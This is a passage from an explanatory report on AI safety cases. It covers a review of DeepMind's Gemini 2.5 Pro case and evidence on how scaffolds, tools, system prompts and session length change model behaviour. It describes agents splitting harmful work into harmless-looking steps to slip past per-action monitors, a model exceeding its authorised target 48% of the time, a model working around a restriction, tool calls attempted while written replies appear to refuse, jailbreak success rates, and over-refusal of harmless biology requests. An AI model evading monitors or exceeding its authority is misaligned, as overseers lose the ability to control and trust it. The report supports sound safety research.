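The term "internal deployment" was just as unclear. It could have meant use by some teams at Google DeepMind or by the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. DeepMind did not identify the teams, their purposes or the oversight that would apply to them.

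Barrett and colleagues drew their own model of the system, with eleven components. Two are human roles: the person who assigns work and the person who reviews or stops it. The language model is a single component. The other eight are the scaffold, prompt assembly, memory, access controls, the tool gateway, safety monitors, logs, and incident response.

The reviewers' statement that DeepMind's tests examined only the language model is probably too strong. They also describe tests in which the model ran as an agent on a Linux computer with access to its configuration files, and such an agent needs some sort of scaffold. Even so, DeepMind had not shown how the test setup corresponded to the one its staff would use.

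#### Why the missing boundary matters

Without a boundary, a reviewer cannot conclude from failed tests that the deployed system lacks the dangerous abilities. The tests of situational awareness mostly ran in single sessions. A deployed agent with memory could collect information about its surroundings over many sessions, or an employee could put the information in the prompt. The agent would then have knowledge that it appeared unable to obtain in the tests.

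A scaffold might also help a model hide harmful work by letting it spread the work over many steps. Barrett and colleagues describe an agent that combines file reads, requests to other software and configuration changes, each of which looks harmless. A monitor that checks each action separately might never raise an alert. The model would then need less skill at concealment than DeepMind assumes in its argument.

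The reviewers therefore gave different grades to narrow and broad versions of the same claim. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. Their grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern. A clear boundary would not have fixed part of the problem, which was that nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks checked essentially the same thing, whether the model could notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its work.

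The missing boundary also affected the first branch of the argument. DeepMind assumed that an AI would face oversight comparable to that of human employees, and would therefore need exceptional stealth to get past it. Some reviewers noticed that this made the safety case look partly like a control argument, although DeepMind presented it as an inability argument. If human oversight supports the conclusion, the safety case has to describe it, but DeepMind did not specify in its paper who reviewed the AI's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut it down.

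Severe harm does not always require stealth. Barrett and colleagues cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In 2012, a mistaken software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed on systems with powerful access. An AI with the same access could make the same mistakes, so a reviewer needs to know its permissions as well as its abilities.

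The reviewers were unsure what "internal deployment" meant, so they could not determine how strong the evidence had to be. In car and aircraft safety, the required rigour depends on how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could control it. A model that a few researchers use in isolation could harm far fewer people than one that edits code for Android.

It is also hard to know when such a safety case expires. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors to the model within four months. But if its engineers had added long-term memory to the system after two months, readers could not have told from the paper whether it still covered the system.

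#### Strengths of the safety case and limits of the review

Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for making a clear inability claim, which avoids the harder task of proving that the model is aligned. They also praised the clear presentation of the argument, the thoughtful tests, and the decision to release those tests publicly. They considered the safety case more explicit about its structure and its dependence on test results than most published justifications for deploying frontier models. DeepMind had itself identified many of the doubts they listed, including that better scaffolds might later improve the model's results.

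The reviewers held the paper to the standard of a real deployment decision, but DeepMind may not have used it for one. The company cited the safety case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, and Barrett and colleagues could not determine whether it had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only exploratory research. A paper that demonstrates a method can reasonably leave "deployment Y" blank, but a company has to fill it in if it relies on the paper to deploy a model.

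The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe, and its counter-cases are not meant to. Barrett and colleagues attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. They ask developers to specify whether a safety case covers the base model, the model with its scaffold, or the full deployment with its tools, memory, monitors and human overseers. They also ask developers to record the model and monitor versions, prompts, scaffolds and tools used in each test. With that information, a reviewer could at least compare the assessed configuration with the deployed one.

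### What OpenAI's documents cover

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover only the stages before deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Within training, however, the boundary is wide. The guidelines cover how developers reward the model, the sandboxes that contain it and the research infrastructure that hosts those sandboxes. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also recommended attacking every service the model could reach during training, including an internet cache, to find weaknesses. Staff are part of the system too, because an urgent alert should go to someone on call.

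*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives further details. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run. One requirement extends beyond training, since OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of agents' activity during evaluations and internal deployment.

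OpenAI could not simply reuse a training safety case for a product, because it relies on different protections in training and deployment. In its November account, the company said that frontier training should happen without live internet access, and that it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring while it is still unsure of a model's alignment. As the model gets more access in deployment, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

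OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to deployment but defines its scope by model, following the categories in Californian and EU law. Its risk assessments apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They apply to internal deployments only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

If the coding agent's developer followed the September guidelines for its newer snapshot, it would have an argument that the training run was safe enough to continue. That run might have taken place in a sandbox with no internet connection, while the customer's agent can now read any web page.

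## How tools, scaffolding and system prompts change a model's behaviour

If a customer's coding agent starts to behave differently, the cause could be a newer model snapshot, a web tool or an edited system prompt. To measure the effect of the tool or the prompt, researchers run the same weights on the same tasks and change only that one part.

Scaffolds, tools and system prompts change the text a language model receives or what happens to the text it produces, but they don't change its weights. The same model can therefore behave very differently in two products.

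### Scaffolds and capability

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves and watching what happens. An AI model has to remember what it learned from earlier moves, and whether it can depends partly on the scaffold.

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two scaffolds, or harnesses, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing earlier material with a summary (compaction).

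Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, so comparing scores within each row of this table is fairer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
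| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by about 36 points and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $17,000. The table also shows that the effect of reasoning effort depended on the harness. Astra's score varied greatly with effort under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the Provider Adapter, though scores so close to 100% leave little room for a difference.

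OpenAI had already found a reason the harness might matter so much when it examined some of GPT-5.6 Sol's games to find out why that earlier model had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also began deleting the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

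OpenAI then ran the model with its reasoning retained and compaction in place of deletion. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later tested Astra and found a large gain from the same two features. Both tests changed the features together, so neither shows how much each contributed.

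People can easily mistake a change of harness for a change of model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol had used the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

All these scores measure capability, based on how well a model solves the games and how many moves it needs. They don't measure whether it would refuse a harmful request or respect a limit on its authority, which OpenAI tests separately. One evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. Because these are two different models, the comparison doesn't show how a scaffold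 affects safety. The ARC-AGI-3 result still matters for a safety case based on a model's lack of capability, because testing with a poor scaffold can make a capable model look incapable.

### Scaffolds and safety

A scaffold can affect safety by changing the request the model receives. It may add instructions, split a question into pieces, or pass an answer to a second copy of the model for criticism. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested three common designs on six models. Its author, David Gringras, registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and the main experiment produced 60,112 scored answers. The questions measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and whether models refused the right requests.

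In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, 75.9% of answers counted as safe when the models answered directly. The figure was 75.1% with ReAct, a scaffold that alternates between reasoning and using tools, and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. Both differences fell within the two-point margin that the paper had set in advance for treating results as equivalent.

The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the figure to 68.6%. It breaks a question into smaller ones, has separate calls to the model answer them, and combines the answers. Most of the test questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually lost the answer options when it broke them up, which may explain much of the drop. In a separate experiment, changing matched safety questions from multiple choice to open-ended raised the share of safe answers by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two formats used different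 scoring methods, so this increase doesn't show that the models became safer.

The average effects are small, but the effects on individual models can be much larger. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the near-zero average would not have predicted either change.

The ReAct result may also be weak evidence about agents that do real work. The scaffold gave the models only a calculator, a text search over the prompt, and a scratchpad, none of which could damage anything. The models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs for which records exist.

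Specialised scaffolds have produced much larger changes. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four OpenAI models in each of five scaffolds built for scientific research. Each combination received 50 requests to make a chemical more harmful, with three attempts per request. A request counted as successful if at least one of the three answers gave harmful help.

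Without a scaffold or a jailbreak attempt, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on one of 50 requests. It did so on 10 in the ChemToolAgent scaffold, 12 in Biomni and 36 in DrugAgent, but on only one or two in each of the other two scaffolds. GPT-6-Luna, the newest model tested, did no worse in any of the five scaffolds than without one when the requests were direct.

However, scaffolds did make GPT-6-Luna easier to attack with an automated method that Lee and colleagues also tested, which rewrites a failed request based on the model's previous answers. The method succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% when the model was in a scaffold. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. One scaffold had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, lowering the success rate by 20 percentage points from 56% without a scaffold.

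Lee and colleagues do not know which part of each scaffold caused the changes, because each one added its own instructions, tools and context and called the model repeatedly. Another AI model judged whether the answers were harmful, and the researchers note that experts should check whether the chemistry is correct. Even so, the weights were the same in each comparison, and a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only by itself would have had no warning of the result with DrugAgent.

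### Tools

A scaffold gives a model a tool by adding a description of the tool to the model's input, including the tool's name and the information it requires. The model can then produce a structured request, such as one to transfer a sum to a particular account, and the scaffold carries it out. Tools therefore change the model's input and let its output cause harm in a new way. A model that learned in training to answer a harmful request with "I can't help with that" may not have learned to avoid the corresponding tool call.

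*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) kept the model and the user's request the same, but added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and the tool specifications to the input. It then measured an internal signal that normally helps to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The added text weakened that separation. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, the signal would rank the harmful one higher about 83% of the time, where 50% is chance. The model could therefore have more trouble recognising a harmful request before it had used any tool.

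*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of models' behaviour in chat with their behaviour when using tools. The researchers tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version, a version with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. Fixed rules classed a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected patient data or lacked a required approval.

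The researchers took the requests that each model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call in the ordinary version with tools. Qwen3-14B had the highest share, at 52%, or roughly 150 of the 289 requests it had refused. Command R 7B had the lowest, at 10%, but it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Some of this gap may be due to wording, because the versions with tools named particular tools and the chat versions named none. Models are also inconsistent, so some requests that a model refused once might have succeeded in a second chat with slightly different wording. The study gives good evidence that a refusal in chat doesn't guarantee safe actions, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the tools alone.

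Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. In four of the five, the signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in the chat version prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mainly because the model stopped using tools. It seldom made a safe call instead. The weaker signal is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

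In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) used identical prompts with and without tools, so differences in wording could not explain differences in behaviour. Their simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. In one example, a model refused to move $2,000 when it had no tools, but made two $1,000 transfers when it had a transfer tool.

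Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, when given a transfer tool, broke or tried to break the rules in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of those that described the transfer ambiguously. However, a chatbot without the tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the study compares what a chatbot writes with what a tool-using model does. They state in their abstract that both models complied perfectly without tools, but their results show that Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases.

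Researchers can also exaggerate the effect of tools by counting statements of inability in chat as refusals. A model that says it has no access to a bank account has not objected to the request, and might well carry it out if it had access. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a reply as a refusal only when the model explicitly objects to the harm.

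A model's written reply can mislead a reviewer about which tool calls the model attempted. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models in simulated workplaces and scored their tool calls separately from their final replies. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused the request and revealed no personal data in its final reply in 266 runs. In 211 of those runs, it had already attempted a forbidden call.

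The same experiment tested software that blocked forbidden calls. With neutral system prompts, the blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 points. But it made no detectable difference to how often the models attempted the calls, so removing it would expose users to the same attempts as before.

### System prompts

A single edit to the system prompt can affect all of a product's users. Its effect is easy to study because researchers can change a few sentences and keep everything else the same.

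Cartagena and Teixeira tested three versions of the system prompt on the six models in their simulated workplaces. All three described the model's role and told it to use the available tools. The first added nothing else. The second added a safety reminder to check that each action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead. The third told the model to call tools proactively and gather as much information as possible. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call, with each figure based on about 750 runs.

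| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The safety reminder helped every model, and it more than doubled GPT-5.2's rate. Most of the scenarios were jailbreak attempts, so these figures don't estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

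A model can also score well by not using tools. In most of the simulated workplaces, any call to a tool that retrieved data counted as forbidden. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs with the neutral prompt, which accounts for most of its lead. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira explain DeepSeek's odd result similarly. Encouragement to use tools made it use fewer, for reasons they could not identify, so its score rose.

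The effect of a system prompt on refusals also depends on the model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave five models 36 requests for help with protein design. A third involved harmless human proteins, and the rest proteins from dangerous organisms or toxins. Each model answered every request five times under each of four conditions: no system prompt, a prompt giving the model the role of a responsible researcher, a prompt vouching for the user as a credentialed scientist, and an instruction to refuse whenever in doubt.

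Amazon Nova Pro refused no requests under the first three conditions and 86.7% under the last. Mistral Large 3 went from 0% to 35.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, refusing 94.4% to 100% of requests in every condition. Most refusals from the Claude models were marked as filtered content, and Weidener and colleagues attribute the models' stability to a filter that runs before the request reaches the model. If so, the system prompt had little effect because the filter had already determined the outcome. The result might not hold for a customer who used the same weights without that filter.

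A high refusal rate is not always safer, since some of the requests tested came from ordinary biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the requests about harmless proteins when it had no system prompt. It refused 61.7% when the system prompt included a statement that the user was a credentialed scientist, although the prompt's author would presumably expect fewer refusals.

Gupta and colleagues also varied the system prompt, and the effect depended on the model. With a safety reminder, the share of chat refusals that became unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. Encouraging the models to use tools made two of the five less safe and three somewhat safer. Engineers can't reliably predict the effect of an edit by reading it, so they have to test it on the model that will receive it.

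Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, similarly argue that a system prompt is evidence of what a developer intends, but only tests of the system's outputs can show whether the model complies. A regulator that checked only the prompt's wording could certify a product whose model ignored the prompt.

### Grok and GPT-4o: a changed prompt and a changed model

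In 2025 the AI company xAI found that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. The change caused Grok to make false claims of a "white genocide", and xAI reversed it. Neumann and colleagues say that Grok needed further adjustments after the reversal. The case shows that instructions can quickly change what a public product tells its users. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody compared the two prompts on a fixed set of questions.

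OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model itself and made it overly sycophantic. OpenAI edited the system prompt in response to criticism, but that was not enough to correct the behaviour, and the company withdrew the update. Comparing the system prompts from before and after the update would therefore have missed the original cause.

### Session length

A long session can be riskier than a short one even if the model's behaviour never gets worse. If an agent has a 1% chance of taking an unwanted action in any hour, and each hour is independent, the chance of at least one such action over 24 hours is about 21%, but a one-hour test would usually find none.

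The model's behaviour may also change as the session goes on. In its July 2026 account of failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, OpenAI reported that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs. Training them to retain instructions better helped them behave well for longer. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the long-running model once kept trying for about an hour before it found a way around one.

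Long sessions also make it harder for safeguards to recognise a problem. A monitor that checks each action separately may approve every step of a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole. OpenAI responded by building a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier tasks, its new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The model may not have attempted the same actions in the replays, so the comparison is not exact.

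### Which effects have the best evidence

The evidence of an effect on safety is strongest for system prompts. Researchers changed a few sentences in the system prompt while keeping the weights, tools and requests the same, and found large effects in several models from different companies. The effect varies and can almost disappear when a filter outside the model makes the decision.

The effect of scaffolds on capability is at least as well established, because the organiser of ARC-AGI-3 measured it directly on its own benchmark. The evidence on safety is more mixed. The largest and most carefully planned experiment found little average effect from two of its three scaffolds, while the chemistry study found large effects but did not identify which part of the scaffold produced them.

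The evidence on tools, which ranks third, consistently shows that a model's refusal in chat is a poor guide to what it does when it can act. But the comparisons also changed either the wording of the request or what counted as a violation, so the size of the effect from tools alone is uncertain.

The evidence is weakest for session length. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and comes from real use, but OpenAI reports no controlled comparison. A proper test would give one model snapshot the same tasks, tools and instructions, and vary only how long it could keep working.

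## Whether a safety case must cover every tool, scaffold and prompt

A safety case has to cover every configuration that the developer allows to run, but the developer doesn't have to test each one separately. Let D be the set of configurations that may run, R(c) the risk from a configuration c, and L the highest risk that the developer or regulator will accept. The safety case has to establish that:

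R(c) ≤ L for every c in D

A low average risk is not enough, because a coding agent could be very safe for most customers and dangerous for those who use one combination of prompt and tools. D also includes configurations that nobody has run yet. If customers can write their own system prompts, it includes every prompt they might write. And if L limits the yearly risk from the whole product, the combined risk of all the configurations in use has to stay within L, so each one needs to stay well below it.

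A developer can assess every configuration, show that even the most capable version stays within the limit, or restrict which configurations may run. Most products will probably need a mix of these approaches.

### Assessing each configuration

Suppose the coding agent's developer lets customers choose from three model snapshots, four system prompts, any combination of the six tools, and three levels of reasoning effort. Each tool is either on or off, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations of tools. The number of configurations is:

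3 × 4 × 64 × 3 = 2,304

Adding the web tool as a seventh tool doubles the number of configurations to 4,608. If each of the original six tools could instead be off, limited or unrestricted, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations of tool settings and 26,244 configurations.

Each configuration also needs many test runs, because serious failures may be rare. To be 95% confident that an agent causes serious damage in fewer than one run in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Testing 2,304 configurations this way would take about 6.9 million runs. Some bad configurations would still pass by luck, including about five of every 100 with a true failure rate of exactly one in 1,000.

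The advantage of covering every configuration is that the developer never has to assume that one behaves like another. *HarnessRisk* (2026) suggests that such assumptions are risky. The benchmark has 128 sandboxed workflows covering six phases of an agent's operation, from initial configuration to recovery after an incident. In tests of 14 combinations of model and harness, the safety ranking of the models changed substantially from one harness to another, so a developer could not assume that the safest model in one harness would be the safest in the next.

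A compromise that requires fewer tests is to cover every pair of settings instead of every full combination. The coding agent would need at least 12 test configurations, because there are 12 pairings of snapshot and prompt. But these tests could miss a failure that occurs only when three settings are combined, such as one snapshot misusing the command line at high reasoning effort.

Exact assessment is realistic for a locked product. With one snapshot, one prompt and a fixed set of tools, the coding agent would have only three configurations, one for each level of reasoning effort. Exact assessment becomes impossible once customers can write anything they like in the system prompt. Even a single configuration can be used in more situations than anyone could test. Buhl and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually for a general-purpose system in open-ended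 use.

### Bounding all configurations at once

If the strongest version of a system can't do something dangerous, weaker versions can't do it either. Testers therefore try to build the strongest version they can, a process called elicitation, and argue that no deployed version exceeds it by more than a stated margin. In symbols:

C(c) ≤ C(e) + m < T for every c in D

C(c) is the score of configuration c on a test of a dangerous capability, and C(e) is the score of the strongest version the testers produced. The safety margin is m, and T is the score at which the capability would become dangerous. The developer also has to justify T by showing that R(c) stays within L for any system that scores below T.

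*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might do this for hacking. One threat in the template is that an AI system could help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker. The test tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. To set T, the developer could measure how well people at each level do on the same challenges with only internet search to help them.

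Suppose that T is 60%, the strongest elicited version of the coding agent's model scores 40%, and the developer allows a margin of 15 points. The sum is 55%, which is below T, so the argument holds. With few tests, it covers all 2,304 configurations and any system prompt a customer writes later, provided that no prompt adds more than 15 points.

#### Finding the strongest version

Testers have to look for a strong version of the model, because the product's default settings may not be the most capable. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues recommend adding tools such as a web browser, building scaffolds and fine-tuning the model on relevant data. Testers should keep revising these on practice tasks until they no longer see avoidable failures and further work brings little improvement. They should test the model both as an independent agent and in conversation with a person,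 because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent more capable than the attacker.

How much effort testers need to put into eliciting a model's capabilities depends on the attacker. They need to do less for unskilled users than for a government with its own hacking teams. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use.

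*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that seven of 12 company policies included commitments on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capabilities during testing. OpenAI's policy was to test with the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the best scaffolds then available. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, it would also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same.

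#### Where the bound can fail

Even this effort doesn't establish a maximum. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework treats a one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. This is a sensible way to read a test score, but a bounding argument requires a ceiling, so the margin m has to cover the whole distance between the test score and that ceiling.

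Nobody can measure that distance directly, because it includes the effect of scaffolds that nobody has built yet. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires a safety margin that allows for incomplete elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. It suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been. In borderline cases, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

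In the hacking example, the bound fails if a later scaffold raises the model's score from 40% to 65%. A jump of that size is plausible, since two harness settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The safety case would then no longer support deploying the product, although the product might still be safe, because T might have been too cautious.

A new tool can have the same effect by supplying a skill or information the model lacked. Goemans and colleagues also worry about attackers with better training data than the testers, such as a government's private collection of software vulnerabilities. They suggest watching public leaderboards for better scaffolds, but acknowledge that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. Setting T conservatively partly protects against improvements the developer never hears about.

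A developer needs the largest margin when it releases a model's weights, because it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. The margin has to cover whatever those people might build for as long as they keep the copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the product when someone finds a better scaffold.

### Why a capability bound doesn't cover safeguards

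An inability argument doesn't rely on safeguards, so a developer can test the model at its most capable and use the result as an upper bound that covers any weaker version. A control argument does depend on safeguards, and testing a safeguard at its best provides little evidence about configurations in which it works less well.

Let S(c) be the share of harmful actions that the safeguards stop in configuration c. A control argument needs a minimum level of protection, s:

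S(c) ≥ s for every c in D

The coding agent's monitor might catch 95% of harmful actions in the developer's trials. One customer then edits the prompt so that the agent combines many small commands into one long script. Harmful actions are harder to detect in the script, so the monitor catches only 70% of them. The share it misses rises from 5% to 30%, a sixfold increase, although the monitor hasn't changed.

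S(c) is zero, its lowest possible value, if a customer switches the monitor off. A developer could use zero as a valid bound for every configuration by assuming that the safeguards stop nothing, but it would then have to show that the agent is harmless without them, which is an inability argument again.

It is also hard to know which configuration is the least safe. Testers can usually make a model more capable by adding tools and improving the scaffold, but they have no comparable guide to what will weaken its safeguards. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites a study by Yin and colleagues that used 750 tasks for agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings and found that the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did. The changing rankings in *HarnessRisk* are further evidence that a developer can't test the least safe model in one harness and assume it has found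 the worst case.

### What tests with the safeguards off can show

Developers often run capability tests with refusals and filters removed, so that these safeguards don't lower the model's performance on harmful tasks, but customers get a product with the safeguards on. Whether a test result applies to that product depends on the claim the result is used to support.

For an inability claim, test results from an unrestrained model apply fairly easily to the deployed product. If the model can't carry out a cyberattack without restraints, adding a filter should not give it the ability. The developer still has to show that the product has no tool or scaffold that would make it more capable than the tested version. It also has to check that removing refusals didn't damage the model. Removing them may require separate training, which could lower the test score by making the model worse at programming.

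If the unrestrained model does cross the threshold, the result shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. It provides no evidence that they can prevent it. For small probabilities, the developer can estimate the remaining risk as:

R(c) ≈ H(c) × q(c)

H(c) is the yearly probability of serious harm without safeguards, and q(c) is the share of harmful attempts that get past them. Suppose H is one in 1,000 and the accepted limit is one in 100,000. The safeguards can then let through no more than 1% of attempts. The risk is half the limit if red-teamers get through 0.5% of the time in the assessed configuration, but three times the limit if they would get through 3% of the time with a customer's own scaffold.

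The calculation assumes that successful attempts are no more dangerous than those the safeguards stop. This may be too optimistic, because the people most able to get past a filter may also be the most able to do damage. The developer therefore needs tests with the safeguards on, carried out by people as skilled as the attackers it expects, in configurations that represent the ones customers run.

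Tests of a model's behaviour with the safeguards off need similar care. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority 48% of the time. That isn't the product's failure rate, because the safeguards might stop most of those attempts, but the result is no evidence that they would.

The *Code of Practice* requires companies that sign it to compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. They must also give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. If the two risks differ greatly, the safety case depends heavily on the safeguards, and a reviewer should ask which configurations the developer tested them in.

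### Defining an operating envelope

A developer can also make D smaller. It sets limits on what may run, builds its safety case for everything inside those limits, and specifies what happens when the system goes outside them. The permitted range is the operating envelope, and it works much like a nuclear plant's limiting conditions for operation. If E is the envelope, the developer has to establish that:

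R(c) ≤ L for every c in E, and every c in D is also in E

The first part is a safety argument about a smaller set of configurations. The second is a claim that the limits are enforced, which is needed because limits don't protect anyone if customers can ignore them.

Makers of self-driving cars already use a related idea, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which an automated system can operate properly. For example, a car might be allowed to drive itself only on motorways in dry weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to general AI systems, and criticizes most audits of algorithms for checking general properties without considering the range of conditions in which the system will operate.

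The domain's limits can reflect permission as well as ability. In an example from *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a robot may be able to navigate a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from doing so at certain hours. If it enters the corridor during those hours, the later safety guarantees no longer apply, however well it moves. Leaving the domain triggers a safe response that the designers chose in advance.

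An envelope for the coding agent might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Limit | Action if the system breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One of the three assessed snapshots | Switch to an assessed snapshot before accepting work |
| Tools | Any of the six assessed tools, and no internet access | Refuse to load any other tool |
| Permissions | Edits only in the customer's codebase, and commands only in the sandbox | Block the call, and pause the session after a second attempt |
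| System prompt | One of the four assessed prompts | Reject the edited prompt and load the standard one |
| Monitor | Running, and catching at least 95% of harmful actions in weekly tests | Stop all edits and commands, and allow only file reading |
| Session length | No more than four hours | Save the work and wait for a person to approve more time |

#### How limits reduce the testing

This envelope still contains all 2,304 configurations, but its limits let the developer cover many of them with a single argument. An agent with fewer tools can usually do less damage, so the developer might test each combination of snapshot, prompt and reasoning effort with all six tools enabled. That leaves 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 configurations to test in full.

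A safety case that covers an agent with all its tools may not cover the same agent with fewer. An agent that loses its search tool might use the command line to search instead, and one that can't run tests might submit faulty code. The developer should therefore also test some configurations with tools missing, especially where the agent could replace a safe tool with a riskier one.

The envelope also covers safeguards, which the capability bound can't. If the agent can't edit files or run commands unless the monitor is working, the developer no longer has to include configurations without a monitor, but still has to show that the monitor works well enough with each of the 36 combinations.

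#### Choosing and enforcing the actions

The right action depends on what the system was doing and which protections remain. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that an agent should recognise when a request or situation is outside its assessed domain and halt, refuse or hand it to someone else. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends automatically giving an agent less independence when a measurement crosses a limit, such as by pausing the tools that act on other systems or making the agent simulate its actions. The coding agent's developer could allow a delay, like the three days a nuclear plant has to repair a generator, only if another safeguard covered the gap.

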